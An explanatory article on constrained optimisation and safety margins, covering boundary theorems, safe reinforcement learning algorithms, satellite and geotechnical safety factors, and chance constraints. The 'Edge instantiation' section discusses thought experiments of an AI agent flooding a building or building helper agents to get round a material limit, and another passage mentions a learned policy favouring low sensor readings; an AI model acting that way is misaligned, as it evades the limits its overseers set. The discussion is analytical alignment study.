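# Safety margins, barrier functions and randomised limits for optimisers that settle on their constraints

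## Why does an optimiser settle on its limit?

An optimiser is any process that picks the option that scores highest on some objective. It may be an algorithm that solves equations, a control policy that a robot has learned by trial and error, or a firm that maximises profit. Most optimisers work under limits. A bridge carries only so much weight, and a factory may emit only so much of a pollutant. When a higher score requires more of a limited quantity, the optimiser usually ends exactly at the limit. A small error in the limit, in a measurement or in execution can then cause a violation.

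Engineers, economists and AI researchers have developed several responses. A safety margin holds back a fixed part of the permitted amount. A barrier function penalises approaching the limit or restricts how fast the optimiser can approach it. A randomised limit gives the optimiser no fixed target. Comparing these methods requires some of the theory of constrained optimisation, which explains why the optimiser ends at the limit.

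### Objective, limit and pressure

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, describe an optimisation problem by its variables, an objective function and a list of constraint functions, each of which must stay at or below a given number. That number is the limit, written b. The options that respect every limit form the feasible set, and the optimal solution is the feasible option with the best value of the objective. (Boyd and Vandenberghe minimise a cost. Maximising a score is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

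The running example has one variable. A firm runs a machine at load x and earns

f(x) = 20x − x²/2,

and the machine's limit is x ≤ 10. A little more load adds to earnings at the rate 20 − x, the slope of f. The slope stays positive until x reaches 20, so a firm without a limit would choose 20 and earn 200. With the limit in place it raises the load to 10 and stops there, earning 150. The constraint is binding, which means that it changes the optimiser's choice: without it the firm would pick a point beyond the limit. The gap, the distance between the point where the optimiser settles and the true limit, is zero.

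At a load of 10 the slope is still 20 − 10 = 10. This slope is the pressure on the limit, the rate at which earnings would rise if the limit were loosened. Economists call it the shadow price, because it is the most the firm would pay per unit for a slightly higher limit, and mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The rate is exact only for small changes. Raising the limit to 11 would increase earnings by 9.5 rather than 10, to 159.5, because the slope falls as the load rises.

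The multiplier is the charge λ per unit of load above 10 at which the firm would stop at 10 even without the limit. With this charge, the firm maximises 20x − x²/2 − λ(x − 10), whose slope is 20 − x − λ. At x = 10, the slope is zero when λ = 10.

| Limit b | Firm settles at | Gap | Earnings | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 87.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 150 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 187.5 | 5 |
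| 20 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 200 | 0 |

In every row at least one of gap and pressure is zero. The general rule has the name complementary slackness, and under mild regularity conditions every optimum of a smooth constrained problem obeys it:

λ(b − x) = 0, where neither λ nor b − x is negative.

The constraint can have slack only when the pressure is zero. (At b = 20 both are zero, because the limit equals the load that the firm would choose anyway.) A designer who wants a gap between an optimiser and a limit will therefore get one from a plain limit only when the optimiser would gain nothing by using the extra room.

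### The boundary theorem

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions bring reward, is a harder case than a firm with one smooth earnings curve. Choices come in long sequences, and chance affects what follows each one. The usual model of such a problem with a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward, incurs a cost, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Every policy has an expected total reward R and an expected total cost C, both of which give less weight to later steps. The task is to maximise R while keeping C at or below a cost budget d.

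Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimiser in this model settles on its limit, as the firm does. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy keeps within the budget, and every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds it, then every optimal policy under the budget has an expected cost of exactly d.

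The proof is by contradiction and represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a table of the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in the occupancy measure. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex because an average of any two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

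1. Suppose that policy A is optimal under the budget and yet costs less than d.
2. Take any policy B that maximises reward without regard to cost. By assumption it costs more than d.
3. B earns strictly more than A. If they earned the same, A would also maximise reward without regard to cost, and A is within the budget, which contradicts the assumption that no such policy is.
4. Average the two occupancy measures, with weight w on B and 1 − w on A. By convexity, some policy has this average as its occupancy measure.
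5. By linearity the reward of that policy is (1 − w)R(A) + wR(B). This is more than R(A) for every w above zero.
6. Its cost is (1 − w)C(A) + wC(B), which stays within d as long as w is no greater than (d − C(A)) / (C(B) − C(A)). Because A costs less than d, this threshold is above zero, and a suitable w exists.
7. The averaged policy keeps within the budget and earns more than A. So A was not optimal.

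The same steps show that a load of 8 is not the firm's best choice under a limit of 10. The unlimited optimum is 20, and the largest weight it can have in an average with 8 without exceeding the limit is (10 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 1/6. This weight gives an average load of 10, which raises earnings from 128 to 150.

The argument applies whether the cost measures money, heat or collisions, but it requires convexity. Neural-network policies don't meet this requirement because their rewards and costs depend irregularly on the network's parameters, and training can end at a local optimum short of the boundary. Fan and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds for the global optimum if the network can attain the best reward available to any policy within the budget. For irregular policy spaces in general, *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) states more loosely, and without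 that condition, that optimal policies under hard constraints should generally lie on the boundary.

### An algorithm that spends the whole budget

Many safe reinforcement learning methods stop short of the limit. Some check only whether a policy is feasible, so a policy far inside the limit passes as well as one on it. Others learn a multiplier that rises with violations and falls with slack, but once it reaches zero, the amount of slack no longer affects the update.

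Fan and colleagues treat the unused budget as reward that the policy could have had, and they calculate how much. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, the directions in which each rises fastest as the policy's parameters change. If the two point partly the same way, a policy with a small unused budget u can spend a fraction β of it, remain strictly within the limit, and gain approximately

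β · u · (g_r · g_c) / ‖g_c‖².

The last factor is a local exchange rate between cost and reward, which for the firm is the slope. At a load of 8, the unused budget is 2 and the slope is 12, so using half the unused budget should raise the reward by about 0.5 × 2 × 12 = 12. The exact gain is 11.5. At a load of 10, the exchange rate is 10, which is the pressure.

Their algorithm, boundary-seeking policy gradient, adds two components at every step. The first is the reward gradient minus its component along the cost gradient, so that a small step raises reward and leaves cost almost unchanged. The second depends on the residual δ = C − d, the signed difference between the policy's cost and the budget:

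−η · δ · g_c / (‖g_c‖ + ε),

where η sets the strength of the pull and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the policy is over budget, δ is positive and this component lowers the cost. When the policy is under budget, δ is negative and the component raises the cost. A cautious policy thus moves outwards to the boundary, and the pull is stronger the more budget it has left.

The paper proves that the residual tends to zero from either side, given exact gradients, smooth reward and cost, a cost gradient that never vanishes, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. For a fixed number of steps T, each of a constant size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared residual is of order 1/√T. The paper does not claim these results for its practical version, which is built on the widely used PPO algorithm. That version has to estimate δ, its distance from the limit, using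 a learned predictor of cost and a correction from recent experience, and the paper describes this estimator as a heuristic.

The outward pull also operates whether or not reward rises with cost. If the firm's limit is 25, the algorithm in its ideal form would carry the load past its best value of 20 to 25, where earnings fall to 187.5. The boundary theorem excludes this case by assumption, and Fan and colleagues add that the end point satisfies the full optimality conditions only if it is a local maximum over the feasible set. Anyone using the method has to know beforehand that the limit binds.

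The experiment used SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a navigation task with a limit on cost, from the Safety-Gymnasium collection of simulated safety problems. It compared the boundary-seeking algorithm with CRPO, which alternates between reward steps and constraint steps, and ESPO, which combines the two gradients. In the training curves, the boundary-seeking algorithm earned the highest reward, with average episode cost close to the limit, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below the limit. The main measure was the absolute distance between cost and limit, which treats one unit over as no worse than one unit under. That suits a spending target better than a safety threshold. The authors also caution that a single task does not establish a general ranking, and an average near the limit does not show how high the cost was in the worst episodes.

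### Drones and thermostats at the budget

Experiments on a simpler learning problem, the contextual bandit, give more detailed figures, including the pressure itself. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, picks one action from a short list, observes the result and starts afresh. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) adds a cost budget to this problem. Its algorithm scores each action by its predicted loss plus a weight times its predicted cost, and favours actions with low scores while still trying the others. In each round it uses the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost of its choice within the budget.

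Every round therefore ends in one of three ways: the weight is zero and the estimated cost is within the budget, the estimated cost equals the budget, or the weight has reached a preset cap. Apart from the cap, this is complementary slackness, enforced in each round.

One of the two test problems was a simulated drone that had to rise to a height of one metre. The learner saw the drone's starting state and payload and chose one of six controllers. Tracking error was the loss, and overshoot was the cost. Fast controllers tracked the target well but overshot it. A policy that ignored the cost overshot by about 2.0 cm on average, while making the most cautious choice in every situation gave 0.44 cm. The other problem was a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. Energy use was the loss, and discomfort was the cost, measured in kelvin-hours per day outside a band from 21 to 25.5 °C.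 A policy that ignored the cost led to about 34.9 kelvin-hours of discomfort a day.

Pandit and colleagues then varied the budget, running each setting for 20,000 rounds. With drone budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2 cm, the average overshoot settled at the budget within a few thousand rounds. At 0.5 cm, close to the lowest overshoot any policy could achieve, it was within 0.05 cm of the budget by the end. In the building, discomfort exceeded the budget while the learner was finding out the effects of each schedule, then fell to it. In all three building runs with altered budgets, discomfort finished within 2 per cent of the budget.

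| Problem | Budget | Lowest loss within the budget | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 30 K·h per day | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Building | 10 K·h per day | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 2 K·h per day | 0.127 | 0.34 |

The pressures can be compared only within a problem, because the scales of loss and cost differ between problems. Within each problem, the pressure rises as the budget tightens. The firm's pressure likewise rises from 5 to 15 when its limit falls from 15 to 5. A stricter limit moves the optimiser to a safer place but also increases what it would gain from exceeding it.

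Pandit and colleagues also prove that a policy that exceeds the budget can outperform the best policy within it by at most the pressure times the excess. At a load of 12, for example, the firm would earn 168, which is 18 more than at its limit. The pressure is 10 and the excess is 2, so the bound is 20.

An optimiser exceeds its limit when the penalty for doing so is weaker than the pressure to exceed it. In a further test, the penalty weight was capped at 0.1. The building's discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the budget of 10, and its loss dropped to 0.057, below the 0.099 that is the best possible within the budget. The drone's average overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm, against a budget of 1.75 cm. With caps of 5 or more, both problems settled close to the budget again. For the firm, a charge of 1 per unit above a load of 10, with nothing else to enforce the limit,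 would lead to a load of 19, because the firm would still come out ahead after paying the charge.

The budget in these runs applies to an average, so some starting states or days may lie above it if others lie below. Pandit and colleagues point out that rounds under the budget can also hide violations in other rounds. A run that alternates between slightly over and slightly under the budget has almost no net excess, yet breaks the budget in half of all rounds. They therefore add up only the excesses. By that measure, their method violated the budget 6 to 9 times less than the two older methods they tested, whose weights depend on accumulated past results and swing more widely around the right value.

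### Unused budget as waste, and the edge as a danger

Whether an optimiser at its limit is a success or a hazard depends on what the limit stands for. Fan and colleagues treat it as a success. In their view, someone has already decided how much cost is acceptable, so a policy that uses less gives up reward for nothing. A firm that stays at a load of 8 forgoes 22 of the 150 it could earn. If the limit is exact and reaching it does no harm, those 22 are wasted. An advertising budget is an example, because the company has already set the money aside and leaving some of it unspent makes no one safer.

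The opposite view starts from limits that are measured or guessed. Suppose the machine's true limit is 9.5, but a faulty test put it at 10. The firm, running at 10, then constantly exceeds the true limit by 0.5. If the firm's best load had been 7, the error would have made no difference. When the limit binds, the firm uses all the extra room an overestimate gives it, because each extra unit of load is worth about 10 to the firm. Noise in execution has a similar effect, because any upward deviation from a load set exactly at the limit is a violation.

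The two views agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether b is an allowance that the optimiser may use up or an estimate of where harm begins. The evidence so far comes from simulators, where the designers define the cost and choose the budget, so the limit is an allowance by construction. These tests measure how well a boundary-seeking algorithm avoids leaving its allowance unused. They provide little evidence about how safe the algorithm would be controlling a robot arm near a person, where it would use whatever room a misplaced limit allowed.

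### Edge instantiation

A related worry in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, concerns quantities that nobody thought to limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to the Edge.org discussion *The Myth Of AI*, that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad, and Russell compared it to the story of King Midas.

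Suppose the firm's limit of 10 is the amount of water in a reservoir. The firm uses x and leaves y = 10 − x for the fish. Its earnings do not depend on y. The firm still settles at x = 10, leaving y = 0. It has no interest in harming the fish, but each unit of water it leaves them reduces its earnings by at least 10.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a similar result for an objective that rises strictly with each attribute it includes but omits others that people value. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because keeping it any higher would use resources that could raise the score. Russell's claim is that this happens "often", whereas under the theorem's stronger assumptions it always does. The problem can remain even when the objective includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers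 objectives that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rates. For any point on the outer frontier of what is feasible, however little people value it, some objective of this kind pushes the outcome towards it. The result does not establish how likely a designer is to choose such an objective.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general pattern "edge instantiation". In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesised that most objectives people might write down or teach have their maximum at an extreme that looks bizarre to a human. His best-known example responds to a proposal to train an AI to make people smile. He replied that filling space with molecule-sized smiling faces would produce the most smiles, because fitting in as many as possible means making each one as small as possible.

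He also argued that the problem is hard to patch. An agent told to fill a cauldron floods the building because more water scores higher. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to move the water. In another version, the score is all-or-nothing, with four buckets counting as full success and further water earning nothing. The agent keeps pouring because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

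Part of this follows from the boundary theorem. In a convex problem, if a patch adds a constraint that rules out every current optimum, the next optimum lies on that constraint. The theorem does not show that optimisation pressure will move to something the patch leaves unconstrained, as it does in the cauldron stories. In the first story, the designers limited what the agent moves but forgot what it can cause others to move. In the second, the pressure moves from the amount of water to the probability of success. The *edge instantiation* essay supports these points only with thought experiments, and Yudkowsky expected the problem to be much milder in less capable systems, which search fewer options. A proof and experiments support the claim that optimisers settle on limits they know about. The claim that patches generally fail is more speculative, but it is a reason to check where each safeguard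 might shift the optimisation pressure.

### Four tests for a response

Every response to this behaviour changes the limit, the objective, or what the optimiser knows about either. We compare the responses using four questions, with the plain limit of 10 as the baseline.

Where does the optimiser settle? Under the plain limit it settles at 10, with a gap of zero.

The optimiser would still gain 10 per unit from a looser limit. This matters even for an optimiser that never breaks the rule, because it would benefit from any way of shifting the limit that sacrifices less than 10 per unit. For example, a firm may lobby for a higher rating on its machine, or a learned policy may come to favour situations in which the sensor reads low.

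If the firm's incentive grows tenfold, so that f becomes 10f, the pressure rises to 100. A limit that cannot give way still holds the firm at 10, but a charge used in its place may not. A charge of 15 per unit above a load of 10 is enough to hold the original firm at 10, but with tenfold earnings the firm moves to 18.5 and pays the charge.

The plain limit offers no protection against error. If the true limit is 9.5, the firm, operating at 10, exceeds it by the full 0.5. If the limit is 10 but the firm's load varies evenly around that figure, the firm is over the limit about half the time.

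## What does a fixed safety margin change?

The simplest way to keep an optimiser off its limit is to subtract a constant, the fixed margin, from the limit before giving it to the optimiser. With a margin of 1, the firm works under the rule x ≤ 9 and settles at 9, for the same reason that it settled at 10 before. The designer's subtraction accounts for the whole gap of 1 between the firm and the true limit.

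The firm earns 139.5 instead of 150, so the margin costs it 10.5. A margin of m costs 10m + m²/2, for any m up to 10. The pressure rises from 10 to 11, since an extra unit of load is worth more at 9 than at 10. A margin on a limit that does not bind changes nothing. If the machine could bear 25, the firm would run it at 20 with or without a margin of 1.

### Why tightening does not lower the pressure

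The pressure rises because the earnings curve is concave, which means that each extra unit of load adds no more to earnings than the unit before it. Let V(b) be the most that the firm can earn under a limit of b. The pressure is the slope of V, which cannot fall when the limit tightens.

1. Take limits of 8 and 10. The firm's best loads are 8 and 10, and it earns V(8) = 128 and V(10) = 150.
2. The load halfway between them, 9, respects the limit halfway between them.
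3. Because the curve is concave, a load of 9 earns at least the average of 128 and 150, which is 139. It actually earns 139.5.
4. V(9) is therefore at least the average of V(8) and V(10). The same reasoning works for any two limits and any weighted average of them, so V is concave too. Its slope can only stay level or rise as b falls.

The proof also covers problems with many variables, as long as the objective is concave and the constraints are convex. With several limits, tightening one cannot lower the pressure on that limit, although it may lower the pressure on others.

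A margin can reduce the pressure if earnings are not concave in load. If the firm earned x²/2, each unit of load would be worth more than the last. The firm would still run at its limit, but a margin of 1 would reduce the pressure from 10 to 9.

If the incentive grows tenfold, the gap does not change. The firm still stops at 9, because the rule x ≤ 9 does not depend on earnings. A designer who can enforce a fixed margin therefore does not need to know how much the optimiser stands to gain, as they would if they relied on a charge. But the pressure rises to 110, and the firm has more reason to get rid of the margin, since doing so would be worth 105 to it instead of 10.5. People who can see a margin may also come to treat it as spare capacity.

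### What the margin buys

Suppose the firm's actual load varies around its target with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If the firm aims for the limit of 10, it exceeds the limit half the time. If it aims for 9, the limit is two standard deviations above the target, and the firm exceeds it about 2.3 per cent of the time.

| Margin | Chosen load | Earnings at that load | Pressure | Violation rate |
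|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 150 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 144.9 | 10.5 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 139.5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 133.9 | 11.5 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 8 | 128 | 12 | 0.003% |

The first half-unit of margin costs 5.1 and cuts the violation rate by 34 percentage points, while the last half-unit costs 5.9 and cuts it by about 0.13 points. Whether the last half-unit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does, which the firm's objective doesn't include.

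A margin also helps protect against mistakes about the limit. If the machine's true limit is 9.5, a firm exceeds it about 84 per cent of the time when aiming for 10 and about 16 per cent of the time when aiming for 9.

The violation rate depends on the size of the error as well as the size of the margin. A margin of 1 gives a violation rate of 15.9 per cent when the error has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.003 per cent when the standard deviation is 0.25. The firm's load, earnings and pressure are the same in both cases, so none of them shows how safe the firm is.

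### Margins on a pair of satellites

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, measured these effects on an industrial design problem involving two telecommunication satellites that share a launch vehicle. A geostationary satellite has to stay above one point on the equator, but the pull of the Sun and Moon and the uneven shape of the Earth disturb its orbit, and it burns propellant to correct this. It can work only as long as its propellant lasts.

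The goal was to maximise the first satellite's lifetime while keeping the second's fixed. The optimiser could vary each satellite's launch mass and the extra time each took to climb to its final orbit. A slower climb uses less propellant. There were five upper limits: climb time and propellant load for each satellite, and total launch mass. Each satellite's mass without propellant also had to equal a set value.

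Without any allowance for uncertainty, the best design gave a lifetime of 20.43 years. The limits on the first satellite's climb time and propellant load were binding, and the other three limits had slack.

Sapin and colleagues then let 18 quantities vary at random, including thruster efficiency, the amount of propellant loaded and the accuracy of the propellant gauge. To save computing time, they fitted simple polynomials to 40 runs of the full model and made 10,000 random draws from them. The 20.43-year design exceeded its climb-time limit in 50.45 per cent of the draws and its propellant limit in 50.30 per cent, but never exceeded any of the three slack limits. Climb time and propellant load varied little, with standard deviations of only 1.28 and 1.43 per cent of their averages. However small the error, if it is symmetric, a design exactly on its limit will violate that limit about half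 the time.

Sapin and colleagues then subtracted margins of one, two and three standard deviations from the two binding limits and reran the optimiser for each margin. They compared the results with reliability-based optimisation, which replaces each limit with a cap on the probability of exceeding it.

| Design | Climb time over limit | Propellant over limit | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
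| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Reliability-based optimisation | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

The satellite's failure rates under the margins are close to those of the firm, whose margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are also one, two and three standard deviations. Each increase in the margin shortened the satellite's lifetime by about a third of a year. In a concave problem, each increase would shorten it by at least as much as the one before. Here the reductions shrank slightly, from 0.35 to 0.34 to 0.33 years, but rounding could account for nearly all of that, and the satellite problem is not guaranteed to be concave.

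Reliability-based optimisation lost only 0.34 years, or about four months, compared with 1.02 years for the three-standard-deviation margin. Sapin and colleagues report this as a 66 per cent smaller loss of performance. However, every iteration of the optimiser needed 40 new runs of the model and a new set of polynomials, and took roughly 100 times as long.

The reliability-based design lasted slightly longer than the design with a one-standard-deviation margin and failed far less often. With normal errors, its failure rate of 0.26 per cent means that the average propellant load was about 2.8 standard deviations inside its limit. The climb time, with no recorded failures, must have been even further inside its limit. If the errors were as large as at the first optimum, the reliability-based design would also have satisfied the two-standard-deviation margins. The optimiser working under those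 margins should therefore have reached 20.09 years, but it reached only 19.74. The errors may have been much smaller at the new design, or some of the searches may have stopped before finding the best design. Sapin and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the 66 per cent is weak evidence of what other projects could save.

A fixed margin and a cap on the probability of violation can give the firm the same stopping point. If its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 1 and a cap of 2.3 per cent both put it at a load of 9. The firm still gains 11 from each extra unit of load, so replacing the limit with a probability changes how the designer chooses the stopping point but not the optimiser's incentive to go further.

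The methods give different results when the optimiser can influence the error. Suppose the firm can buy a better controller for 2, which halves the standard deviation to 0.25. Under the 2.3 per cent cap it buys the controller, because it can then run at 9.5 and earn 142.9 after paying for it. Under the fixed margin it has to stop at 9 with either controller, so buying the better one would only reduce its profit by 2. It would instead switch to a cheaper controller with a standard deviation of 1, which would raise its violation rate to 15.9 per cent. The fixed margin restricts the load but not the error, so Russell's warning about unconstrained variables applies to the error too.

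### One number for very different risks

Most of the evidence on flat margins comes from civil and aerospace engineering, where the usual tool is a safety factor. Hansson (2006) explains in *Safe Design* that a factor multiplies or divides, whereas a margin adds or subtracts. The two are interchangeable for a single known limit. For example, dividing a limit of 10 by 1.11 has about the same effect as subtracting 1. Numerical safety factors date from the nineteenth century. They still play a major role in design standards, according to *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems* (2022), although critics have complained since the 1950s of inefficient designs and inconsistent reliability.

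Structures with the same safety factor can have very different probabilities of failure. *Risk Assessment and Management for Geotechnical Design of Offshore Installations* (Lacasse, Nadim and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a chart based on more than 75 dams, slopes and retaining structures. The chart relates the safety factor to the yearly probability of failure at four levels of engineering quality. Across those levels, the probability ranges from one in ten million to one in a hundred for a factor of 1.5, and from one in ten thousand to 50 per cent for a factor of 1.3. A structure with a high factor and poorly known soil can therefore be more dangerous than one with a low factor and well-known soil. The probabilities rest partly on the judgement of the engineers who drew the chart, and Lacasse and colleagues warn against using it to derive a failure rate from a factor.

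They also recalculated the foundations of three North Sea platforms for a target failure probability of one in ten thousand a year. The original designs required steel piles driven 90, 51 and 45 metres into the seabed. The probabilistic calculation allowed 75, 27 and 38 metres, so the flat factor had been too large at all three sites. For other ways of calculating pile strength it was too small. The three newer methods used a factor of 1.5, but the factor needed to reach the target ranged from 1.20 to 1.72, depending on the method and the site. The established method used 1.3 and needed between 1.35 and 2.36. (The calculations date from 2013, and engineers have since revised the estimates of how accurate each method is.)

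The same problem arises within a single structure. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Methods in Geotechnical Engineering* (1995) notes that the same safety factor can correspond to significantly different probabilities of failure in different modes. A designer who applies one factor to every mode may therefore spend money on a part that is already safe and leave another part weak.

A fixed safety factor also stays the same when engineers learn more. Lacasse and Nadim (1998), in *Risk and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering*, compared analyses of one North Sea platform from 1975 and 1993. By 1993, engineers had gained better soil tests and two decades of storm records. The uncertainty in the strength of one important clay layer fell from 25 to 15 per cent of its average, and the uncertainty in the extreme load on the most heavily loaded pile fell from 15 to 10 per cent. The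 required factor under extreme loading was 1.5 in both years.

The same safety margin can be too large for one reliability target and too small for another. del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino (2018), in *Cutting the Double Loop*, simulated the design of a hollow cylinder under tension, using a material whose strength varied by 10 per cent. US rules for commercial aircraft require a deliberately low estimate of material strength and a factor of 1.5 on loads. Following these rules made the cylinder thicker than necessary for 99 per cent reliability, but too thin to limit failures to one in ten million. del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed the rules to achieve a particular failure probability, but complain that the resulting margin is "unintentional, and opaque to the designer".

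A failure probability counts violations but does not measure their size. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, give the example of a structure overloaded by 0.01 kilonewtons and one overloaded by 100. Each counts as one failure. With normal errors and a margin of 1, the firm exceeds its limit 2.3 per cent of the time, by 0.19 on average. If the load is instead exact except for a surge of 5 units that occurs 2.3 per cent of the time, the violation rate is the same, but each violation is 4 units over the limit. Doubling the margin nearly eliminates violations in the normal case but leaves their frequency unchanged in the surge case.

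Chaudhuri and colleagues propose constraining the average of the worst outcomes instead. If the average of the worst 2.3 per cent had to stay within 10, the firm would run at about 8.8 with normal errors and at 5 with surges. This is a much better guide to the margin than a flat number, provided the designer knows about the surges.

### Why flat margins survive

Designers often do not know about the surges. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. In principle, probabilities can describe the variation in loads and materials. But several distributions often fit the data equally well around the average but differ widely at extreme values, which makes a calculated probability of one in ten million hard to trust. The other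 three are mostly errors in the theory or in its use, and a calculation cannot easily include the chance that it is wrong.

Flat margins are also easy to use. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, discuss the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who tried to calculate the best distance from braking performance, reaction times and the value of arriving early would be distracted from the road. In toxicology, a common rule is to take the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect in animals, divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and often divide by another 10 because people vary in sensitivity. Clausen and Cantwell regard such rules as methods for reaching decisions and do not claim that they define the best decision.

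Simple rules are also easier to check. An inspector can tell from one accurate reading whether the firm has set its load above 9. To distinguish a violation rate of 2.3 per cent from one of 5 per cent, the inspector would need several hundred observations or would have to trust the firm's own model of its errors. An optimiser constrained by a model can also exploit the model's flaws. If the firm's model gives a standard deviation of 0.25 when the true figure is 0.5, a 2.3 per cent cap on the violation rate allows a load of 9.5, and the actual rate is 15.9 per cent. In the cylinder simulations, designs based directly on estimated material strength were too weak unacceptably often, because the optimiser treated every overestimate as real strength.

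Saving computation is a weaker argument for flat margins. The hundredfold increase in the satellite study came from rerunning a complex model at every step of an optimisation. J. M. Duncan argues in *Factors of Safety and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* (2000) that simple reliability analyses take little more effort than conventional ones and can use the same data. Lacasse and colleagues quote him as saying that applying one safety factor to widely varying degrees of uncertainty "is not logical."

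The critics are right about errors that designers can measure. A fixed safety factor doesn't account for what designers know about those errors, so it can waste material at one site and leave too little strength at another, as the pile foundations show. Hansson's argument justifies some allowance for errors outside the model, but it doesn't determine how large the allowance should be. In practice, designers base the size on experience. Earth dams built conservatively with a factor of 1.5 have failed at a rate of about one in ten thousand a year. That record is a good reason to use 1.5 for another such dam, but it gives little support for using the same factor in a new kind of structure.

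Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. A firm that has measured its error at 0.25 could set a margin of 0.5 to cover it and add another 0.5 for whatever the measurements missed. It would again run at 9, but its designers would know that they could reduce the first half of the margin by improving the controller, and that they had chosen the second half by judgement.

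## How far must a limit be tightened when it is measured with error?

A tightened constraint is a limit moved inwards by a margin computed from the size of the possible error. Designers often start from an acceptable violation rate and need to find the margin that achieves it. This is a short computation when the error is normally distributed and independent of the optimiser's choice. It is harder when the error has an unusual distribution, builds up over time, or influences the choice.

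### From an acceptable violation rate to a margin

A chance constraint caps the probability of exceeding a limit. Suppose the firm aims for a load of x and its actual load is x + e, where e is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer wants the probability that the actual load exceeds the limit b to be at most δ.

1. The actual load exceeds b when e is greater than b − x.
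2. Dividing by σ turns e into a standard normal variable, so a violation occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds (b − x)/σ.
3. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The violation probability is at most δ when (b − x)/σ is at least z.
4. Rearranging gives x ≤ b − zσ.

The chance constraint is now an ordinary limit tightened by zσ. With δ = 2.3 per cent, z is 2, so an error with σ = 0.5 again puts the firm at 9.

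Kanno (2021), in *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments*, proves the same result for a structure with many uncertain dimensions, using a linear approximation of the constraint. There σ combines the variation in every dimension, weighted by how strongly each affects the constraint. When the designer knows the mean and spread of the errors only roughly, Kanno requires the chance constraint to hold for every mean and spread in a given set. If tests show only that the firm's average error lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and its standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst combination requires a tightening of 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.4, so the firm runs at 8.6.

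The value of z depends on the error being normal. If the designer knows only the error's mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality shows that tightening by σ√(1/δ − 1) instead keeps the violation rate within δ for any distribution.

| Permitted violation rate | Tightening, normal errors | Firm's load | Tightening, any distribution | Firm's load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 9.36 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
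| 2% | 1.03 | 8.97 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 1.16 | 8.84 | 4.97 | 5.03 |
| 0.1% | 1.55 | 8.45 | 15.8 | none possible |

If a firm may exceed its limit 2 per cent of the time, the stronger guarantee reduces its earnings from about 139 to 109. But a firm that relies on the figure of 1.03, which assumes normally distributed errors, could exceed its limit as much as 19 per cent of the time if the errors follow a different distribution with the same standard deviation.

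Learned policies can have cost distributions that are far from normal. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) used Cantelli's inequality to train policies with a permitted violation rate of 2 per cent. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to move fast on a limited battery. Its average cost ended about 6.1 standard deviations inside the limit. If the costs were normally distributed, that margin would give about one violation in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about two in a thousand. The average violation rate stayed below 2 per cent in all three test tasks, but the robot scored only 81, against 203 for a rival method that violated the limit 3 per cent of the time.

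### Tightening by the worst disturbance

If an error has a known maximum, the designer can rule out violations by tightening the limit by that maximum. In a system that changes over time, however, an error at one step affects later steps, so the designer has to work out how much error can accumulate.

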